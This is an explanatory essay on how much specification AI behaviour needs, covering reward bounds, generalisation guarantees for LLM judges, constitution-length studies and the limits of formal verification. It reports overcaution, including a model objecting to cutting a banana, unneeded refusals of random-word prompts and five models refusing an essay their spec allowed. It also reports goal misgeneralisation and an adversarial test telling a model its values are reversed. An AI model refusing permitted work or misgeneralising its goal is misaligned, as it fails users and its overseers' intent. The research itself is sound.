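A reward function that is safe for a very capable agent may need to contain millions of bits of information about what its designers want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound for an agent that knows its environment and maximises a reward based only on outcomes. For the agent to be safe, its reward function must contain at least D ÷ a bits of this information. D compares the lowest performance that the designers consider safe with the performance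 of an agent maximising an arbitrary reward. If these are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The denominator, a, is the chance that an agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. If a is one in a million, the reward function needs at least 2.3 million bits. The bound is this large because most acceptable outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designers have to identify a huge number of them in advance.

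The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This excludes short rules such as the fire rule, which settles the right output for half of the door's inputs at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same value, where *a* becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that *a* could be as small as before, but this depends on the groups. If an agent could reach a broad group such as "the power grid keeps running" in 90% of possible environments, the same formula requires only 2.6 bits. The result shows that safe reward functions are long if acceptable outcomes have no pattern, but it doesn't establish how much of a pattern they have.

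### A correct signal that leaves behaviour open

A reward can be correct in every training episode and still fail to determine what the system learns. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind studied such cases in 2022 and called them goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, an agent earned a reward for each coloured sphere it visited in the correct order and a penalty for each it visited out of order. It trained alongside an expert player that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that player too and collected penalties.

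In the boat race, the reward was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. Here the reward was right, but "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "follow the other player" earned the same rewards throughout training. More episodes of the same kind could not have distinguished the two behaviors, no matter how many bits each episode conveyed. A single episode with a misleading player could have, but someone would have had to think of including it.

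Patel suspects that something similar happens in language models. A general method and a narrow shortcut can earn the same reward, and a model is likely to try the shortcut first and more often, so training reinforces it. He suggests this could be why models that excel in coding competitions still leave obvious bugs in larger projects.

### Description length and the error rate

A random sample can put an upper bound on a system's error rate even if many wrong functions also fit the examples. If someone chooses the function before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound. The probability that the error rate on m independent examples falls more than ε below the true error rate is at most e^(−2mε²).

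Learning chooses the function after seeing the data, so the limit has to hold for every function that learning might choose. One way to achieve this is to give each function a binary code in advance, so that no function's code is the beginning of another's. If L is the length of a function's code, the values of 2^(−L) then add up to at most 1. We can therefore allow each function a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L), and the total stays within δ. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

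true error ≤ observed error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound adds the following to the observed error:

| Code length of the learned model | Added to the observed error |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (one function, chosen in advance) | 0.012 |
| 100 bits | 0.060 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.187 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.589 |

The last figure is useless for a yes/no task, because guessing is wrong only half the time. Above about 29,000 bits (less than 4 kilobytes), the bound allows an error rate of 100% even for a model that made no mistakes on the sample.

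L is the length of the learned model's code, not the length of the specification. Two models that learn from the same 10,000 examples and make the same number of mistakes on them can have very different guarantees because one has a shorter code.

The size of the specification matters through m, the number of examples. Quadrupling m halves the added term. This is one of the few cases in which a longer specification reliably supports a stronger claim, but only because the extra examples are independent draws from the same source. Listing each example ten times makes the specification ten times as long without strengthening the claim.

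The code can be in any language, as long as people choose the language before they see the data. Otherwise, they could invent one in which the finished model has a one-digit name. The language can include a large existing model, so that only the changes to that model count towards L. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take 208 bits. With the 7,500 problems in their training set, the added term would be about 0.10, if everything else had been settled without using those problems. If the original model's pre-training data had included them, the bound would not apply.

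### Bounds for language models

PAC-Bayes bounds generalize this method. They start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over models chosen before seeing the data. The penalty grows with the distance between the prior and the distribution that learning produces. The Occam bound is similar to the special case in which learning selects one model and the prior gives that model probability 2^(−L).

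A full language model has billions of parameters, so its L is usually too large for the bound to exclude anything. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for language models, but these bounds covered only how well a model predicts the next token.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply the method to models that judge whether another model's replies are safe. They adapted five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four datasets. The original judge is part of the fixed language, so only the code for the adaptation counts.

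The method builds on the tiny adaptations of Morris and colleagues and rounds each trained number to a few bits. For one judge with 32 layers, the trained numbers took only 64 bits, but recording a separate scale for each layer took another 512. Using one scale for all the layers cut the total from 576 bits to 80.

This version gave the tightest bounds in all 40 combinations of judge, dataset and measure of error. Adaptations with LoRA, the standard method for training a small add-on to a frozen model, gave vacuous bounds every time. On the largest dataset, the LoRA adaptations took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe, too many for its 300,567 examples to give a non-vacuous bound.

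On the same dataset, the compact judges had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the LoRA judges, but they had better guarantees. Their certified error rates were between 16.9% and 22.6%, while the bound for the LoRA judges was 100%. Even a judge certified at 16.9% could be wrong on about one reply in six. With so many examples, the length of the code adds little to the bound, and most of the certified error comes from mistakes the judge actually makes.

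The certificate applies only while the prompts and the model being judged stay the same. It also treats the labels as correct, so it bounds how often the judge disagrees with the people or systems that labelled the data.

Description length matters here because the same examples are used for both training and certification. If the researchers instead set aside 10,000 examples and test one finished model on them, the model counts as a function chosen in advance. The added term is then 0.012, whether the model has 13 parameters or a trillion. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but note that it uses up labelled examples, which can be scarce (one of their datasets had only 792).

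Another approach measures the training process instead of the model. A learning method is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes how well the resulting model does on any input. A stable method's models should do about as well on new data as on the training data, because they can't depend too heavily on particular examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, formally verify stability. Their software tracks a range for every parameter throughout training, wide enough to cover the effect of replacing any one example. The resulting bounds are far tighter than earlier sound bounds, and they don't depend on the length of the model's code. But they limit the gap between training and true performance only on average, over all the training sets that could have come from the same source, so the gap for a particular trained model might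 be larger.

### Rare failures

When a system passes every test, Hoeffding's inequality gives a needlessly weak bound on its failure rate. A system with failure rate p passes m independent tests with probability (1 − p)^m, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/m. After m tests without a failure, we therefore have 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/m, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

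With 10,000 tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, about 40 times lower than the 1.2% from Hoeffding's inequality. For the car that drove a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, the limit is three failures per million miles. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure in m tests raises the limit from 3/m to about 4.7/m.

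The rule assumes that the system was fixed before the tests. For a model that makes no mistakes on its own training examples, the codes from the Occam bound give a version that includes L:

true error ≤ 1 − (δ × 2^(−L))^(1/m).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model with a 1,000-bit code has an error rate of at most 6.7%, while the limit for a model with a 10,000-bit code is 50%. The 50% limit makes sense because 10,000 bits are enough to memorise 10,000 random yes/no labels, and a model that has only memorised them can do no better than guess on new inputs.

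The addition networks show that a network can have a low failure rate and still compute the wrong function. Each 10-bit network passed a validation check on 20,000 pairs of numbers, which by the rule of three limits its failure rate to 150 pairs per million. Strictly, the limit should be somewhat higher, because the researchers repeated the check during training until the network passed. Even the worst of the ten faulty networks, with 29 errors, was wrong on at most 111 test pairs per million. All ten were therefore within the limit, although none had learned to recognise addition exactly.

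## Length and ambiguity in written rules for language models

A proposed sum is either right or wrong, so researchers could count the addition networks' mistakes. Written rules for language models rarely give such definite answers, because someone has to interpret them. Writers often add detail to leave less room for interpretation. Researchers have tested whether the added detail leads to better decisions, using rule sets that range from 30 characters to more than 300,000.

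### Rules for robots

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) compared 339 rule sets for robots, which they call constitutions. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a constitution, a description of a situation (often with a picture) and an instruction, such as to leave a kitchen with the stove on. The model then decided whether the instruction violated the constitution. The score is the percentage of decisions that match people's judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable. Guessing gives about 50%.

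People wrote some of the constitutions, such as the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Language models generated most of the long ones and amended many of the others. To amend a rule, a model invents a situation in which following it would be wrong, then rewrites the rule to cover that situation. For example, Asimov's first law forbids injuring a human, so a robot might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

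The researchers tested each constitution in two modes. In the adversarial mode, they told the model in the prompt that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still follow the constitution strictly.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You decide" | 63 | 76.1% | 29.9% | 53.0% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
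| "Good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 robot rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| The same 32 rules, amended ten times | 67,032 | 87.5% | 72.8% | 80.1% |
| 128 robot rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The longest constitution in this table has the highest average score, 9.2 points above that of Asimov's laws. Only 1.3 of those points come from the normal mode, where the three highest scores that Sermanet and colleagues list belong to constitutions of fewer than 1,200 characters.

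Length is also an unreliable guide to the average score. Two constitutions of about 12,500 characters differ by almost eight points. Adding ten amendments to Asimov's laws tripled their length but lowered their average from 75.1% to 67.7%. The best constitution is 24 times as long as the one that scored 82.3% and scores two points higher. The benchmark has only 1,140 human labels for its validation questions, so two points are roughly 23 answers. The highest of 339 scores is probably due in part to luck.

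Adding rules can also create new mistakes. In a live demonstration, a model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

The same text can affect models differently. On questions based on hospital injury reports, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. The best constitution for both models on these questions had six rules.

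### What the adversarial mode measures

A model can score well with a very short constitution because it already knows what people consider dangerous. The adversarial mode is meant to remove that advantage. If the model's own values favor wrong answers, any correct answers should come from the text. Sermanet and colleagues therefore treat the average score across the two modes as a rough measure of how much useful information a constitution contains.

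The adversarial mode does not fully separate the effect of the rules from the model's own values, so some correct answers in that mode still come from the model. With "You decide", the model was right 76.1% of the time in the normal mode, so a full reversal of its values would have given 23.9% in the adversarial mode, but it scored 29.9%. With no constitution, a full reversal would have given 16.4%, but the model scored 33.6%. The model without a constitution also answered a different question, whether the instruction was undesirable, so its scores are not a fair baseline for the others.

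The adversarial mode also depends on the kind of words a rule contains. "Do not exit the fenced area" is short, but reversing good and bad hardly affects it. A long text with repeated instructions to be good and avoid harm would be much easier to reverse. The score therefore reflects how much the rules rely on the reader's values, but not how much they rely on the reader's knowledge, such as what a fence is.

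A very long constitution might also score well because it distracts the model from the few sentences telling it to reverse its values. Padding a short constitution to the same length with irrelevant text would test this. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, since the two constitutions of about 12,500 characters scored 63.4% and 78.9% in this mode.

### Principles used in training

Gemini had the whole constitution in its prompt for every question. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses the rules during training instead. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how a copy of the model criticises a reply using one randomly chosen principle. The process repeats with a new principle each time, and the revised replies become training data. A longer list therefore doesn't give the model more to read at once, but each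 principle shapes a smaller share of the data.

In an early experiment, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared one general principle with a list of specific ones. The list had four principles for each of five traits the researchers wanted to discourage in a model's replies, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. A language model used these principles to choose the better of two replies, and a second model learned from its choices to score new replies. For comparison, the researchers trained another scoring model with principles whose only criterion was what was best for humanity.

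The general version was almost as good at discouraging the five traits. Human raters judged a chatbot trained with it to be almost as harmless as one trained with principles against specific harms. But detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms, and only large models learned to recognise many of the traits. Kundu and colleagues also warn that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to a model whose reasoning people can't inspect.

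Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested whether a shorter list could replace a longer one. They started with 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and looked for those that tended to favour the same replies. Removing the redundant and less stable ones left 15. They then trained two copies of a model with 8 billion parameters on 11,230 conversations, one with each list:

| Test | Original model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
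|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass its safety training | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Resisting misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |

The list of 15 principles did better than the list of 58 on two of the three tests. Part of the reason might be that each principle in the shorter list applied to more conversations (about 750, compared with about 190, if the researchers sampled principles evenly). The experiment used one small model and one training method, so it doesn't establish how many principles a larger model needs.

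Better safety scores also did not mean that the models followed their principles. For each of the 58 principles, another model chose between a reply from a trained model and one from the original model. On average, it preferred the trained model's reply about 46% of the time, whichever list of principles the model had trained with. The trained models won most comparisons on avoiding aggression but lost more than three quarters of those on ethical sensitivity.

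Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, started with people's choices between pairs of replies and searched for principles that would reproduce them. Each principle counted as a vote for one reply or as an abstention, and the reply with more votes became the prediction. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 20 to 30 principles, and on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, it fell because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

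This doesn't show that 30 rules are enough to govern a model. Even the best methods reproduced only about two thirds of the choices on new data, and guessing would reproduce half. The test sets had between 128 and 400 comparisons, so even a rule that could save someone's life would almost never affect the score if it mattered only once in 10,000 conversations.

### How many instructions a model can follow at once

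A model might lose track of some of the rules in its prompt. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the IFScale benchmark, in which a model has to write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. Each word counts as one instruction. In July 2025 the best of 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68% of the 500 words. It was nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, while weaker models got worse almost immediately as the list grew. Models were most likely to favour instructions near the start of the list when there were about 150 to 200 of them.

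Newer models do better on this test. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated it in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Leading models included every word on lists of 500, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words. Apart from one dip, GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on lists of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half on lists of 2,000.

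Some failures had little to do with losing track. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output limit on reasoning and wrote no report. Claude refused some prompts because the random vocabulary combined words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide".

Models do much worse when the instructions are more varied. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of constraint, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5 did best, but when given seven constraints, it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve models fell below half with three constraints or fewer.

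The two results are compatible partly because the studies scored models differently. Arize counted the share of instructions that a model followed, so a report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses 50. Vasileva counted a reply as a success only if it met every constraint. Vasileva's constraints were also harder. To include a word, a model needs to use it only once, but to write exactly 50 words it has to keep count throughout. Performance fell twice as fast with each added structural constraint as with each added vocabulary constraint.

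Vasileva found that failures to follow different rules were nearly independent. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p and failures are fully independent, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. At 99% per rule, the probability is 93% for seven rules and 10% for 225, the number of Model Spec clauses that Guo and Wolfe tested. Few of those clauses apply to any one reply, so the document's length matters less than how many rules apply at once.

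Asking models to plan first did not help. Letting them correct their work, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two constraints.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) proposes a standard measure, the largest number of rules a model can be given while still applying a set share of them correctly. Each rule in its test replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so knowledge of the subject can't help. GPT-4o mini, an old model, could handle 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when the required replacements were packed as densely as possible into the text. The limit therefore depends on the task, even for one model and one kind of rule.

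### Searching for conflicts and gaps

A program can check whether a report contains the word "revenue", but most rules about behaviour need interpretation. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), says that clear rules are predictable and easier to evaluate but "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgement can adapt to new cases. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a model interpreting such rules to a judge. When earlier cases support several answers, a judge chooses between them by considering justice or policy, while a model relies on patterns from its training that its developers may not know.

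Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for such cases automatically. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversation, then had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Writing it would follow the user's instructions but could mislead the board.

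Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever value divided the models more. If six models score 2 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 1.5, which the researchers counted as high. Of 300,000 varied scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced wide divergence across most of them.

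Models from different companies may disagree because their developers follow different rules, so the researchers looked for faults in a single rule set by checking replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models read the spec and judged each reply by majority vote. One judge, o3, was also among the five models tested. The judges found that all five replies violated the spec in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly. When the scenarios were divided more finely by level of disagreement, the rate was 0.7% for the least divisive and 9.7% for the most divisive.

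If five replies differ widely and none complies with the rules, there may be no way to comply, as with a contradictory formal specification. The researchers found conflicts of this kind by reading the scenarios. For example, the Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricts dangerous information, so a model may break one of these rules whether it answers a borderline request or refuses it.

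Other scenarios revealed vague wording in the spec. When asked about charging different prices in rich and poor regions, one model emphasised fairness and another market forces. The judges found that neither took an objective point of view, but the spec does not define what an objective view of this question would be.

The statistics alone don't prove that the spec is at fault. Even among the most divisive scenarios, at least one model passed about 90% of the time. All five models could also share a weakness, and a verdict of "ambiguous" from the judges counted as a failure. High disagreement helps researchers choose which scenarios to read, but they have to read them to find evidence of a fault.

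### Longer definitions and closer agreement

Disagreement can also help people improve a rule set. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote detailed definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime for content moderation. The harassment definition has more than 300 lines. To refine the definitions, they had models from different companies apply them to the same conversations. When the models disagreed, an AI system traced the disagreement to a passage and suggested a change for a person to review.

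On held-out conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment. With the long definition, they disagreed in 0.4 of every 1,000, a 57-fold reduction. The extra text reduced disagreement because it settled particular cases, such as insults aimed at fictional characters or at the AI itself. For hate speech, which is easier to define briefly, there was less disagreement to remove.

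The benefit also depends on the reader. GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model, still disagreed with Opus in 5.9 of every 1,000 conversations, often because it reacted to a harmful word and missed the exception that followed. When three people applied the long definition of non-violent crime to difficult test cases, they were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000, compared with 84 for three leading models.

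Longer text did not remove all ambiguity. In most of the remaining disagreements that the researchers checked, the models cited real but different passages. For example, one passage might flag any slur, while another exempts educational discussion. The definitions also specified how cautious models should be, but two models could interpret "high" or "moderate" caution differently.

The reduction may partly reflect a narrower definition. Harassment is rare in ordinary conversations, and the long definition excludes many borderline cases, leaving as few as 16 positive examples in one part of the data. A definition that never flagged anything would produce perfect agreement but be useless. Agreement rates are therefore more informative when reported with the number of cases each definition flags.

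### When agreement and disagreement mislead

Models can agree because they share a habit that conflicts with the rules. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All five OpenAI models refused, probably for the sake of accuracy. But under the Model Spec, models should also present views from across the spectrum of opinion, and the spec's tobacco example rules out ethical objections. The judges concluded that all five refusals broke the spec. Giving more weight to accuracy could justify the refusals, but the models' agreement does not show which reading is right.

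Berlin and Swanda insist on models from different companies because models from one family may share biases, which makes their agreement weak evidence that a text is clear. Even models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data.

Judges can also agree that very different replies comply. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user in a dangerous area who asks how to build weapons for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others offered no alternative. Every reply passed because the Model Spec did not distinguish between them.

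Disagreement between models can mislead too, because a model may answer differently when asked again. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested four models on ambiguous shop policies, and all four agreed in only 4.2% of cases. When the researchers ran each model three times on a smaller set, two runs of the same model agreed only 44.7% of the time on average. Runs of GPT-4.1 agreed 69.5% of the time and runs of GPT-5 34.2%, while the two models agreed with each other 21.1% of the time. Some of the disagreement between models is therefore variation between runs, although vague policies may cause that variation.

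Clifford and colleagues found that when two models both considered a principle relevant, they chose the same reply about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated runs of one model. With only two replies to choose from, random choices would agree half the time. So different readings of the principle account for part of the disagreement, and variation between runs accounts for much of the rest.

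The method of combining principles also affects decisions. Clifford and colleagues gave the same list to a language model, which could weigh the principles in any way, and to a program that counted the principles' votes. The two agreed only 73% of the time, rising to 78% after the researchers improved the principles. They conclude that people should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it, because the list does not determine how to resolve conflicts between principles.

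### What tests of ambiguous rules can certify

In the Model Spec experiment, the compliance rate ranged from 51.9% to 64.5% depending on which model judged the replies. Three models judged the same 5,000 replies. Claude Sonnet 4 found problems with 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%.

Testing more replies would give a more precise estimate of what each judge accepts, but it would not close this gap or establish whose reading is correct. If all 5,000 replies were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of only about 1.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, while the judges differ by 12.6. Zhang and colleagues checked examples of these disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations rather than careless mistakes. In one, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the judges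 disagreed about whether leaving out established science breaks a rule about factual accuracy.

A test can still certify a narrower claim, such as "for requests from this source, this version of the judge accepts at least 90% of the model's replies". The sampling bounds for labelled examples apply if the requests are a random sample and the model, the judge and its instructions stay fixed. Requests written to provoke conflicts, like those of Zhang and colleagues, are not a random sample of ordinary use, so a model's failure rate on them is not an estimate of its failure rate in ordinary use.

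Developers can make a claim of compliance less dependent on one reader by counting a reply as compliant only if several different judges accept it. In the most divisive scenarios, all five OpenAI models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail a reply. A reply that passes the stricter test complies under every judge's reading of the specification, though not necessarily under the reading its authors intended.

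A program can check some rules without a judge, such as a requirement that a reply have exactly three paragraphs or avoid a forbidden word, so a test of those rules measures compliance itself. Developers can also settle individual disputes by adding rulings to the text, as Berlin and Swanda did. If OpenAI added a ruling that a curriculum may omit evolution when a parent asks, judges would have a definite answer for that request, but they would still have to decide whether the ruling covers a history course that leaves out a war.

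## What a proved property leaves unsettled about behaviour in the world

Some rules leave judges nothing to disagree about, and a verifier may be able to prove them for every input. A proof that a system satisfies a property S still shows that the system behaves as intended only if three further premises are true:

- S captures what people intended.
- The model of the environment is accurate.
- The deployed system is the one that somebody verified.

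Suppose someone proves that the door controller outputs "open" whenever fire = 1. The proof doesn't show that an open door is enough to let people escape, that the fire bit is 1 in every real fire, or that the installed controller runs the verified program.

### A failure of each premise

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith collected failures of all three kinds in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He imagines a program that has to split a number C into factors A and B, where the specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, a provably correct program can answer 1 and 14, which is useless. If the specification also forbids 1 as a factor, the program can answer −1 and −14. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) had opened a critique of program verification with the same difficulty, quoting the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone could show that a precise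 definition of correctness matches a vague intuitive feeling for it.

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The designers' model of the environment had left out the moon, which had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. A proof that the system met its specification would probably not have helped, because the specification would have left out the moon as well.

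In another American warning system, a faulty chip put random digits into the count of incoming missiles and caused a false alert. A proof about the program would have remained valid, but the machine was no longer running the program correctly. Software can cause the same problem. Donaldson points out that a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can silently produce wrong code, and neither a code review nor a proof about the source will reveal it. Similarly, rounding can make a network violate a property that was proved assuming exact arithmetic.

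### Whether anyone can verify a physical machine

Smith argues that these failures have a common cause. A computer works from a model that leaves out most of the world, but its actions take place in the whole world. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but no such theory of how models relate to the world. A "proof of correctness" shows only that a program agrees with a specification written in terms of the same model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency". Simulations have the same limitation, because they also run on a model.

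Better specifications help only to a limited extent. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 °C. A cold plastic bag might satisfy it, while a working refrigerator would violate it if a customer put a running toaster inside. People understand such contracts because they share common sense, which a formal specification can't rely on.

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about algorithms, because they are logical structures, but not about programs, because they are causal models of those structures. He concluded that no method of guaranteeing a program's performance can be both completely reliable and generally applicable, even in theory.

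In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, formal-methods researchers accused Fetzer of misrepresenting their goal, which was never an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019) offers a shorter refutation in *Fetzer*. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that any program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware, so verification is possible in at least one case.

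Ladkin's example refutes the claim that verification is always impossible, but its specification is equivalent to "true", so it carries 0 bits and every machine satisfies it. If a specification requires the machine to do something, the proof must assume that the hardware executes its instructions correctly. Tests can support this assumption but can't prove it. Proofs about machines are therefore conditional, as Fetzer argued, but they still have value.

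The value of proofs depends on which premise usually fails. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If so, proving that code meets its requirements would prevent few accidents. Proofs are more useful for security, because attackers often exploit code that doesn't meet its requirements. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

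### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to make the environment model an explicit part of the certificate. In their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, this "world model" predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The world model lets people verify claims about outcomes, such as "nobody is trapped", and not only claims about inputs and outputs, such as "the motor receives the signal to open".

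Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Formal logic, with neural networks that interpret some human concepts | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
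| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for failures | A sound bound on failure, with a proof that people can read |

OpenAI's Model Spec with a language model as the grader would be near the bottom of the specification scale, at level 2 of 7.

The guarantee has to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong, whatever happened before. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps needs an ε of about one in 100,000.

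The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, since the proof doesn't supply it. Testing the model on ordinary data may underestimate ε, because an AI that searches the model for the best plan may choose a plan due to the model's errors about it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, similarly concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

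People are especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow a set of possible human behaviours, with the verifier checking the specification for each. This creates no difficulty for the fire rule, since the door should open whatever visitors do. But it can make the proof impossible for a car, because if pedestrians may do anything, one may jump in front of the car when it is too late to stop. The designers then have to exclude some behaviour, and the guarantee doesn't cover what they exclude.

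Some critics think the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is useful, but it doesn't make the assumptions accurate enough for a strong guarantee. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow so easily, because an AI needs to predict only whether its own plan will work and can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every harmful outcome in the specification.

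### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that such proofs will soon protect anyone from the most serious AI threats. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal bugs in the lander's software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

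Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

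One reply to the essay calls this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could meet that specification by comparing each order with a list of banned sequences, without simulating a body. But someone has to decide what goes on the list, and a customer might order harmless-looking fragments and join them elsewhere. The narrow property is much easier to prove because it leaves out a lot of what people want to prevent.

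Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, argued in reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, in its comments, that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems for verification. He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter objected that engineers rarely derive their models from that theory and usually rely on measurements instead. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics don't supply, so even a perfect theory of physics would leave gaps.

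Designing for verification works best for a system's own behaviour. For example, a program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. A sceptic in the same discussion asked how anyone could prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Such a proof would need a model of all the software the program might reach.

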